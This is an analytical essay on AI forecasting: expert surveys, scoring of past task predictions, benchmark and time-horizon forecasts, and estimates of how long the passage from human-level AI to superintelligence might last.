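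The wording of their milestone is also in some doubt. Epoch AI describes it as covering every task, seemingly including robotics. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that helped to run the survey, describes it as covering every cognitive task. A respondent who pictured only desk work could reasonably give a date years earlier than one who also pictured plumbing. The 17-year gap between the dates given by these volunteers and by the researchers of 2023 therefore combines a difference in outlook, about a year of further progress and perhaps a difference in the event being forecast.

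Groups also disagree about narrower questions. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

### Forecasts of single tasks

Forecasts for HLMI can't be scored until it arrives, but the researchers surveyed in 2016, 2022 and 2023 also predicted when AI would be able to do several dozen narrower tasks. Many of those predictions can now be checked, and the table compares some of them with what happened.

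| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 (asked in 2016), 2027 (asked in 2022) | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2024 (asked in 2016), 2025 (asked in 2022) | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 (asked in 2016), 2025 (asked in 2022) | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 (asked in 2016), 2027 (asked in 2022) | 2025 |
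| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 (asked in 2023) | 2026 |
| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 2019 (asked in 2016), 2024 (asked in 2022) | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | early 2022 (asked in 2016), 2027 (asked in 2022) | not by 2023 |

The 2016 dates come from Grace and colleagues' averaged curves. The 2022 dates are Alexander's figures, which use the median of the respondents' answers. In 2023, Alexander and two other judges decided which tasks AI had completed.

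On that scoring the 2016 respondents did very well. Of the milestones that Alexander could grade, AI reached six earlier than their median date and missed the date on six others. Only one result, the failure to beat people at Angry Birds, fell outside the respondents' 90% range. Alexander was especially impressed that they had picked 2023 for the history essay, the year in which he judged that AI could write one. But his 2023 is the median of individual answers, and Grace and colleagues' combined forecast was 2026, so the forecast was either exactly right or three years late, depending on how one combines the answers.

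The 2022 respondents did much worse. AI reached nine milestones before their median dates and none after, and eight of the nine came before the dates by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. Some had already happened when the survey went out. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, yet the median date for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents might have assumed that a survey would not ask about past events, so Alexander also looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey closed. The median forecasts had put those four to ten years away.

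Alexander suggests that experts did so well in 2016, and a similar group did so badly six years later, because respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task and give the same number whenever they are asked. He borrows the idea from Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that forecasts always place transformative AI about thirty years ahead. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for the typical milestone slipped by three years, whereas it would not have moved if respondents had held firm dates and would have slipped by six years if they had always given the same number of years. By this account, an answer of "seven years" for a history essay was correct in 2016 and would have seemed just as natural in 2022, though it would have been quite wrong by then.

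Mathematics produced the largest errors. The Putnam is an undergraduate contest with problems that are hard even for very gifted students. In 2016 the combined forecast was that AI would match the best entrants in 33.8 years. In November 2025, about 24 years ahead of that forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 points out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human entrant had scored 90.

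VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the 2023 respondents gave a median of 27 years for AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward each. A proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was made with AI after three years. The survey's wording requires a solution "without more input from humans", so whether this proof qualifies depends on how much mathematicians contributed. A strict reading might delay the date by some years, but is unlikely to delay it by 24.

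In 2025, LEAP's experts considered a similar event with a looser condition. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. The fact that the event happened doesn't make a 60% forecast wrong. But the usual squared-error penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 60%, 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%, so the more cautious experts scored much worse.

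One task on the list is only partly complete. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals in about 2059, and respondents in 2023 expected it in 2045. AI systems proved several results of that quality in 2026. But the milestone also requires them to do so routinely and to come up with the theorems themselves, and the most celebrated proofs have settled questions that people had posed.

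Respondents also misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks. In 2023, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, but it solved one after only three years. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gives a slightly better assessment of the earlier respondents, who seem to have had some sense of which areas would advance fastest. By 2023, text and coding had advanced faster than they forecast, and games and robotics more slowly.

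### Forecasts one year ahead

Benchmarks are standard sets of problems with a score, so they are cleaner tests than "a good history essay". The AI Digest's volunteers forecast the best scores at the end of 2025, along with some measures of AI's effect on the world. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
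| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

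The volunteers' benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. They were seven points too high for SWE-bench Verified, about 13 points too low for OSWorld, and 20 points too low for Cybench. Part of their accuracy was due to lucky timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so people who answered afterwards could see a FrontierMath score of 24% instead of 2%.

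The survey's respondents underestimated revenue by almost half, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. The survey had given them a starting figure that was several months old, and a correct one would have been about $6.4 billion. Many of them expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. Actual revenue grew about 4.8 times.

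More typical experts have made larger errors on benchmarks, nearly always by underestimating progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites the institute's September 2025 paper, in which both subject experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts).

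The same thing happened again within weeks. In November and December 2025, LEAP's panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented on the institute's post that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, and earlier models had between them already solved three, so on a test this short, two more correct answers can equal the progress forecast for five years.

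### The time horizon

Benchmarks have a ceiling of 100%, and the best models now often approach it within a year or two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, therefore uses a measure without a ceiling, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

To find it, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to the model. Models nearly always succeed at tasks that take a person a minute and fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a falling curve to these results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

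P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^b must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour. Two reports about the same model can therefore give very different horizons, and a horizon means little without its success rate. The horizon measures the length of the task, not how long the model runs, since the model may finish a three-hour task in minutes.

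In the LEAP survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3.0 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters'.

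The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. In November 2026, METR estimated that the horizon at 50% success was doubling every 3.6 months. An error in a growth rate compounds. Over two years, doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 11, and doubling every 3.6 months by about 100.

### Dates that came too early

Older forecasts tended to err in the other direction, giving dates that were too early. I. J. Good hoped for an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and many others were similarly optimistic. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

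In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level machines, drawn from a collection of 257 predictions about AI. More than a third placed the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions looked much like ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, so that they will live to see it.

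Their collection has an obvious weakness as a guide to expert opinion, because people who publish a date unprompted tend to have an exciting one. Michie's audience in 1972 had to answer whether or not their views were exciting. Most chose fifty years or more, meaning 2022 at the earliest, and nothing has refuted them. So it isn't true that experts always expect AI too soon.

Professional forecasters do better than chance on AI, but less well than on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis by Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points over all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI, though the AI questions may just have been more difficult.

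### What errors on tasks imply for HLMI

Simon's forecast for all human work was too early, while recent respondents' forecasts for some tasks have been too late. Both errors are possible because HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the last task AI masters. If a forecaster expects AI to master research mathematics in 2045 and house wiring in 2047, and the mathematics comes nineteen years early but the wiring comes on time, HLMI still arrives in 2047. Subtracting the average error on tasks from the HLMI date would therefore be a mistake, especially when progress has been faster than forecast in text, code and mathematics but slower in robotics.

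The 2023 survey's results show why we shouldn't read too much into any one task. Respondents dated HLMI to 2047 and the solution of a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis to 2050. Proving theorems is among the tasks that people do, so machines should solve such a problem no later than they reach HLMI. If we took the order of the dates literally, the proof of November 2026 would mean that machines can now do everything, including wiring.

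Accurate short-range forecasts don't settle the date either. The AI Futures Project observed that its volunteers had been about right on benchmarks and that, naively, this would put the world on track for their HLMI date of 2030. But volunteers who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the 2025 scores about as well as those who expected it sooner. People who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress toward AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Much of their dispute is about how far a model that excels at tidy, checkable problems still is from doing a whole job.

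The errors are still a reason to take earlier dates for AGI more seriously. Since 2022, respondents have mostly underestimated progress on mental work, sometimes by decades, so their sense of how hard such tasks are deserves less trust than it had. This bears more directly on LEAP's 2050 date, which concerns only non-physical work, than on Grace and colleagues' 2047 date, which also depends on progress in robotics. The errors give much less guidance on how many years earlier the dates should be, because the benchmarks on which forecasters underestimated progress leave out much of what an ordinary job requires.

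## Does a median date say how long the passage will take?

Forecasters can agree on a median date and still expect very different transitions. Suppose Ana is certain that machines will go from human level to superintelligence in a single week, but has no idea which week between 2030 and 2060 it will be. Ben is certain that the change will begin in 2030, proceed steadily and end in 2060. Asked for the year of the singularity, both may answer 2045, but Ana means that the week is as likely to come before that year as after it, while Ben means that the transition will be half complete by then.

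They have very different expectations of 2045. Ana thinks the change is about as likely to be finished by then as not to have started, and she puts the chance that it is under way on any given day at about 1 in 1,600. Ben is certain that he will be living in the middle of it. An interviewer could tell their views apart only by asking when the change begins and when it ends. Ana would answer 2045 to both questions, while Ben would answer 2030 and 2060.

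People confuse a wide forecast with a long transition partly because the charts look alike. Ana's cumulative curve rises from 0% in 2030 to 100% in 2060, and a chart of the machines' progress in Ben's world would have the same line. The line shows Ana's confidence on the first chart and the machines' progress on the second. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast rises from a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 to a 50% chance by 2047. That twenty-year gap comes from the respondents' uncertainty and disagreement about when HLMI will arrive, and a respondent who expects it to arrive overnight can widen the gap as much as anyone else.

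Readers can make the same mistake with forecasts from models. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts separate dates for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence, so a reader can distinguish the wait before the passage from the passage itself. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of that model's 33 parameters, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Those 21 years are a range of dates for one milestone, not a prediction of how long coding will take to automate.

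There may also be no single event that a date could mark. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that a series of transformative changes across science and technology could be a better picture than one large step when AGI arrives. They leave open whether the changes will take months or decades.

### Within two years, within thirty years

A few surveys have included questions about how long the passage will take. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI, in their easier sense, will exist at some point. Respondents then gave the probability that machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within 2 years and within 30 years. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

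Grace and colleagues asked about machines vastly better than humans at all professions, and the median answers in both 2022 and 2023 were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Their definition of HLMI is stricter, so respondents were counting from a later point, which should leave less progress to make. But the end point was also further off, because it covered all professions instead of most, so these answers don't cover the same interval as the other survey's.

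The median respondent also gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress worldwide within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. Both figures are higher than the chances given for vastly superhuman machines. Respondents may have thought that huge numbers of machines only somewhat better than people could speed up technology a great deal.

Respondents also rated the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median answer was "about even chance". That is hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of dramatic acceleration within two years, unless respondents put a lot of probability on years three to five or read the argument's "could" as a weak claim. Grace and colleagues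 conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

### How little two points fix

Neither survey asked how many years the passage would take, so anyone who wants a median length has to guess the shape of the curve between two points. If a is the percentage for two years and b the percentage for thirty, a straight line reaches 50% after

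2 + 28 × (50 − a) / (b − a) years.

On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 years to 4 counts as much as going from 15 to 30, and the line reaches 50% after

2 × 15^((50 − a) / (b − a)) years.

The table applies both formulas to the median answers.

| Respondents | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Median length, straight line | Median length, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10% | 75% | 19 years | 11 years |
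| – AGI conference attendees | 15% | 90% | 15 years | 7 years |
| – philosophy of AI conference attendees | 10% | 60% | 24 years | 17 years |
| – Greek AI association | 5% | 55% | 27 years | 23 years |
| – most cited authors | 5% | 50% | 30 years | 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 10% | 50% | 30 years | 30 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 10% | 60% | 24 years | 17 years |

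The choice of scale changes the estimated length by seven or eight years for the largest groups, and nothing in the answers favours either scale. Other assumptions about the shape of the distribution give different lengths. Suppose superintelligence had a 10% chance of arriving within two years, and the same chance of arriving in each year that it had not yet arrived. Its chance of arriving within thirty years would then be 79%, close to the 75% in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and the median length would be 13 years.

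The two points don't even rule out a very short median. Someone might believe that superintelligence will come within three years of HLMI if the feedback works, but not for a century if it doesn't. If they think the feedback has a 60% chance of working, their median is under three years, yet they could answer 10% within two years and 60% within thirty, the same as the median respondent in 2023.

The answers give even less guidance about how long the passage could last at most. The 40% of probability left after thirty years covers a passage of 31 years, a passage of 300 years and no superintelligence at all. An 80% interval for the length would start at two years, but its upper limit is unknown and might not exist.

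Two features of the surveys add to the doubt. The answers behind Müller and Bostrom's medians varied widely, and their means were 19% and 62%. Using the means gives a median length of 22 years on a straight line and 14 on a logarithmic scale, about three years longer than using the medians. The surveys also asked about length only in the fixed-year format, which gave a median wait for HLMI itself twice as long as the other format did. If the format had the same effect here, the lengths respondents actually have in mind would be much shorter than those in the table, but nobody has tested this.

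### Where the thirty years come from

The researchers chose the thirty years in these results. Müller and Bostrom offered two horizons, and their respondents picked a percentage for each from a menu. If they had offered 2 years and 50 years instead, people would now quote a figure for 50 years. Their abstract makes thirty years sound like a finding when it says that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence "in less than 30 years" after HLMI. That is a fair summary for the AGI attendees, who gave it a 90% chance. The most cited authors gave it 50%, so for them a passage longer than thirty years was as likely as a shorter one.

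The other well-known thirty-year figure, Vinge's, was the wait before superhuman intelligence. He expected the transition itself to be short.

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed a passage of about thirty years as their own estimate. The closest match is in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), a collection of replies to Vinge. One contributor, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for warning about the dangers of AI, divided the singularity into two stages. The slow stage begins when the first beings that surpass people, perhaps in only one area, start "complicating history". Technology and intelligence then improve each other, which can go on for a generation. The fast stage begins when somebody writes an AI that can rewrite itself, and the rest may take a fraction of a second. Yudkowsky gave no median date, but he guessed that the singularity would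 come between 2005 and 2030, the same window as Vinge's.

Yudkowsky gave no evidence for his figure of a generation, which is an upper limit on a stage he thought people could skip by building a self-improving AI directly. His scheme is still useful because it shows that the passage can be both slow and fast, in different stages. A forecaster who holds this view could date the singularity to the start of the slow stage or to the final second, and the two dates might be twenty-five years apart.

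The philosopher Max More, another contributor to the *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that big improvements in intelligence beyond the human level might take years, decades or even centuries. His main reason was that people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to make themselves much smarter. A machine that thinks at a human level but faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. More did not say when the surge would begin, and a range from years to centuries is hardly a forecast of thirty years. His argument is also weaker than it looks, because people cannot copy themselves or edit their own brains, as machines could with their software.

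Kurzweil's forecasts do imply both a date and a length, although he doesn't present them that way. AI Impacts reports that he expects human-level computers by 2029, and he puts the singularity in 2045. The gap between those dates is sixteen years, about half of thirty, but much of that time is for changing people rather than machines.

Some definitions exclude a long passage. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* requires the change to finish within a relatively short time of starting, "at most, perhaps a decade". Ben's thirty-year transformation would then not be a singularity, and if asked when the singularity will happen, he would have to answer "never". A survey using this definition would leave out forecasters who expect a slow change, or count them as doubters, so its median date would depend on beliefs about length even though no one was asked about them.

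The writer Kevin Kelly goes further and calls the singularity an illusion. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, he argues that it will always seem about to happen, even after the real shift has passed. The claim is hard to test, but it suggests that a gradual change would be hard to date in practice. Ten years into Ben's passage, people might still say it was a decade or two away.

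### Asking for the number of months

Forecasters on Metaculus have been estimating the length directly since the end of 2021, in answer to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021). They estimate the number of months from weak AGI, the easier of the site's two versions of general AI, to the first superintelligence. Each forecaster draws a whole probability curve, so there is no need to interpolate.

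| Snapshot | Forecasters | Median length | Middle half of the forecast | Median date for weak AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42.2 months | 12 to 142 months | 2 October 2027 |
| October 2025 | 332 | 32.6 months | not shown | 27 September 2027 |
| 2026 | 357 | 28.1 months | 8 to 117 months | 3 September 2027 |

Between the first and last rows, the median length fell by a third, from three and a half years to a little over two, while the median date for weak AGI moved by 29 days. Anyone who followed only the date would have missed how much the forecasters' expectations about what comes afterwards had changed.

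Some of the fall may be due to the 74 forecasters who joined in between, rather than to people changing their minds. The group is also small and probably unusual. About 1,800 people have forecast the date of weak AGI on Metaculus, five times as many as have forecast the length of the passage, and those who answer a question about superintelligence may be the ones who find it plausible. The question could stay open until 2150, so they have little prospect of being scored and less reason to forecast carefully.

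Even so, the Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that the passage will take less than ten years, while the AI researchers of 2023 gave only 60% for less than thirty, even though their starting point seems much closer to superintelligence. The Metaculus forecast also has a long tail. In the 2024 snapshot of casens's question, 10.7% of the probability lay beyond 600 months (fifty years).

### Why medians of successive steps don't add up

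Adding a median length to a median date does not reliably give a median date for superintelligence, because the sum of two medians is not, in general, the median of the sum. From the 2023 survey, 2047 plus 17 or 24 years gives 2064 or 2071, but neither is the researchers' median date for superintelligence.

The physicist Michael Nielsen described the simpler problem of whether all the steps happen at all. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, split Vinge's story into three events. Computers reach human intelligence within a century (A), they quickly make themselves far more intelligent (B), and the world changes beyond recognition (C). Each can happen only if the one before it does, so

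p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A),

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A has happened. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance should give the whole story only 34%. Nielsen thought a reasonable person could choose anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two steps and from 0.2 to 0.9 for the last, which puts the singularity between 0.2% and just over 70%.

The surveys' questions about length correspond to p(B|A) with a deadline. Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists, so their 60% is the chance of superintelligence within thirty years after HLMI, not the chance that superintelligence will ever exist.

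Adding the median times of successive steps can also give the wrong median for the whole. Suppose a step has a 60% chance of taking 1 year and a 40% chance of taking 30 years, depending, for instance, on whether it needs a new idea. Its median is 1 year, so adding the medians of two such steps gives 2 years. But if the steps are independent, the chance that both are quick is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. There is a 48% chance that exactly one is slow, for a total of 31 years, and a 16% chance that both are slow, for a total of 60 years. The median for the whole is therefore 31 years.

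If both steps depend on the same missing idea, they are either both quick or both slow. The total is then 2 years with 60% probability, so adding the medians gives the right answer. The median for the total therefore depends on how the steps are connected, which can't be worked out from two published medians.

There is some reason to expect a later date to go with a longer passage. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively by their account, that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Suppose, for illustration, that human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and superintelligence needs 1,000 times more than that. At tenfold growth, the wait for human-level AI is three years and the passage takes another three. At fourfold growth, each takes about five. Research feedback could break this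 connection by shortening the passage much more than the wait. Genewein and colleagues also warn that small uncertainties about growth rates compound so quickly that a mean or median forecast may be of little use to people making decisions.

Adding medians from Metaculus produces a contradiction. In the 2026 snapshot, the median date for weak AGI was September 2027 and the median time from there to superintelligence was 28 months, which add up to January 2030. But the median date for the harder version of general AI was November 2030, so superintelligence would arrive ten months before it. Different people answered the three questions, and few of them may have checked their answers against each other. Some of the contradiction may also disappear if the full distributions, which are heavily skewed towards late dates, are combined instead of just their medians.

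### Alexander's dates and gaps

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026) forecasts the date and the length of the passage separately. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates how long after AGI each of several later milestones will arrive.

| Milestone | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
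|---|---|---|---|
| AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| "Bostromian" superintelligence, able to advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

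These are Alexander's judgements alone, and he describes the last row as a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others. The table shows what a median date leaves out. His date of 2034 is compatible with a Bostromian superintelligence in 2036 and with none before 2084, and he gives each outcome a substantial probability.

He expects the step to genius level to be short because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert in many fields within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, machines took only a few years to go from beating professionals to beating everyone. But the step could take longer because there is less training data at the top of the human range. AI's skills are also uneven, so a system might outdo an expert in most respects and still make mistakes that no genius would make.

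The passage to Bostromian superintelligence has a much longer tail because technology may need time to spread before anyone can improve on it. People find the next invention by tinkering with the current one, and if each generation of technology takes more than a year to spread, nobody can fit a hundred generations into a year, however intelligent they are. Alexander raises this objection himself and replies that progress has already sped up by orders of magnitude, with more discovered between 2025 and 2026 than between 4100 and 4000 BC. That speedup shows such acceleration is possible, but it took six thousand years.

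His median date for AI surpassing the greatest human minds is about six years before his median date for ordinary AGI having taken over half of knowledge work. This difference gives an estimate of the gap between capability and use that the RAND study describes.

The gaps all start at AGI, so they overlap, and 4, 10 and 10 should not be added to get a transition of 24 years. Adding only the last 10 to 2034 is more reasonable, but the result, 2044, is not necessarily Alexander's median date for Bostromian superintelligence. If the length of the gap did not depend on when AGI arrived, and the probability were spread evenly between his quartiles, the chance of such a superintelligence by 2044 would be only about one in three, and the median would fall in the late 2050s. But Alexander expects some obstacles, such as shortages of computing power, to delay both AGI and what follows, which would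 bring the median back towards 2044.

In the scenario he finds most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, and the automation of most jobs and Bostromian superintelligence both follow in the late 2030s. That passage takes about eight years and ends well before 2044. This scenario comes earlier than the medians because delays can add much more time than shortcuts can save. So a reader could accurately quote him as expecting superintelligence in the late 2030s, the 2040s or the 2050s.

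Alexander and the researchers of 2023 give similar chances that the passage will take more than thirty years. If his probability between 10 and 50 years is spread evenly, his chance is about 37%, compared with their 40%. They differ much more about the chance that it will be over within a decade.

All of Alexander's figures assume no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research. This is a large assumption, because he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. He thinks a good pause could provide 20 to 50 years of extra time, though the two countries might not need all of it. A pause that began before AGI would delay AGI, while one that began afterwards could lengthen a ten-year passage to thirty years or more without changing the date of AGI.

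## Why might machine ability pass ours only over decades?

In a September 2007 keynote talk in San Francisco, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, then a professor at MIT and a senior figure at iRobot, argued that the singularity is a period, not an event. According to *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* (Corwin, 2007), he pictured computing spreading gradually through human life, and he thought a powerful AI was about as likely to emerge by accident as a 747 in somebody's back yard. He also warned against imagining an advanced AI in today's world, because people and their surroundings will have changed by the time AGI arrives. Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons, for example, had no grounds for predicting aircraft noise.

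Brooks allowed for periods of fast progress. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reports that he applied exponential growth to robots. In 1978 a robot cart drove itself 20 metres in six hours. The robot car Stanley later completed a desert race course in about the same time, and Brooks inferred that the distance had doubled every two years. Such growth can also stop. Another of his formulas had a $400 iPod holding 10 gigabytes in 2003, with capacity doubling each year, which gives 1.3 million gigabytes by 2020. He thought that would be enough for every film ever made, but no $400 player came close to that capacity.

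Even Kurzweil, in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event". The dispute is therefore about how long the period lasts. The case for decades is that machine ability is uneven, more thinking can't speed up some parts of research, and each new gain is harder than the last.

### Many abilities, passed at different times

Brooks divided intelligence into parts in an essay for *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), a special report in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that any true AGI would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected it would not come before 2030.

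AI has since far surpassed a four-year-old's language ability, while robots' hands have improved much more slowly. Brooks has not softened his view of robots' physical abilities. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, quotes him as writing that a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is much harder to make than most people imagine. If the passage begins when machines pass people at the first important ability and ends when they pass them at the last, one ability that machines are slow to master is enough to make it long.

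AI's abilities are uneven within intellectual work too, not just between intellectual and physical work. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The same month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. VP ≠ VNP had been open since the late 1970s. The best human specialists had failed for decades to solve either problem.

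The best models are much weaker at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The team estimated that human researchers would do so 77% of the time. General progress has not closed this gap so far. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

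The test is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may be little better than chance or nearly as good as some people. It did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answer the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

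The human standard is uncertain too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the 77% figure applies to pairs the team selected for clear preferences. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right.

In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI agents read a field's papers up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in all, which the researchers compared with the papers that the same field published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions that people pursued, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which counts against the possibility that the agents had simply seen opportunities that people missed.

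Other tests of research skill give the opposite result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well a model chooses experiments once someone has set the problem. The model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate AI wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not count. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks set the standard. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an even larger gap on a safety problem with a measurable goal. AI agents closed 97% of the distance between a weak method and an ideal one, compared with 23% for a method that people had tuned.

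AI is ahead of people in some parts of research and behind them in others, even within AI safety. It tends to be ahead on tasks that can be scored quickly, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks of that kind. When nobody learns for years whether a choice was good, AI has fewer corrections to learn from. This is a reason to expect AI to take much longer to surpass people at the last abilities than at the first.

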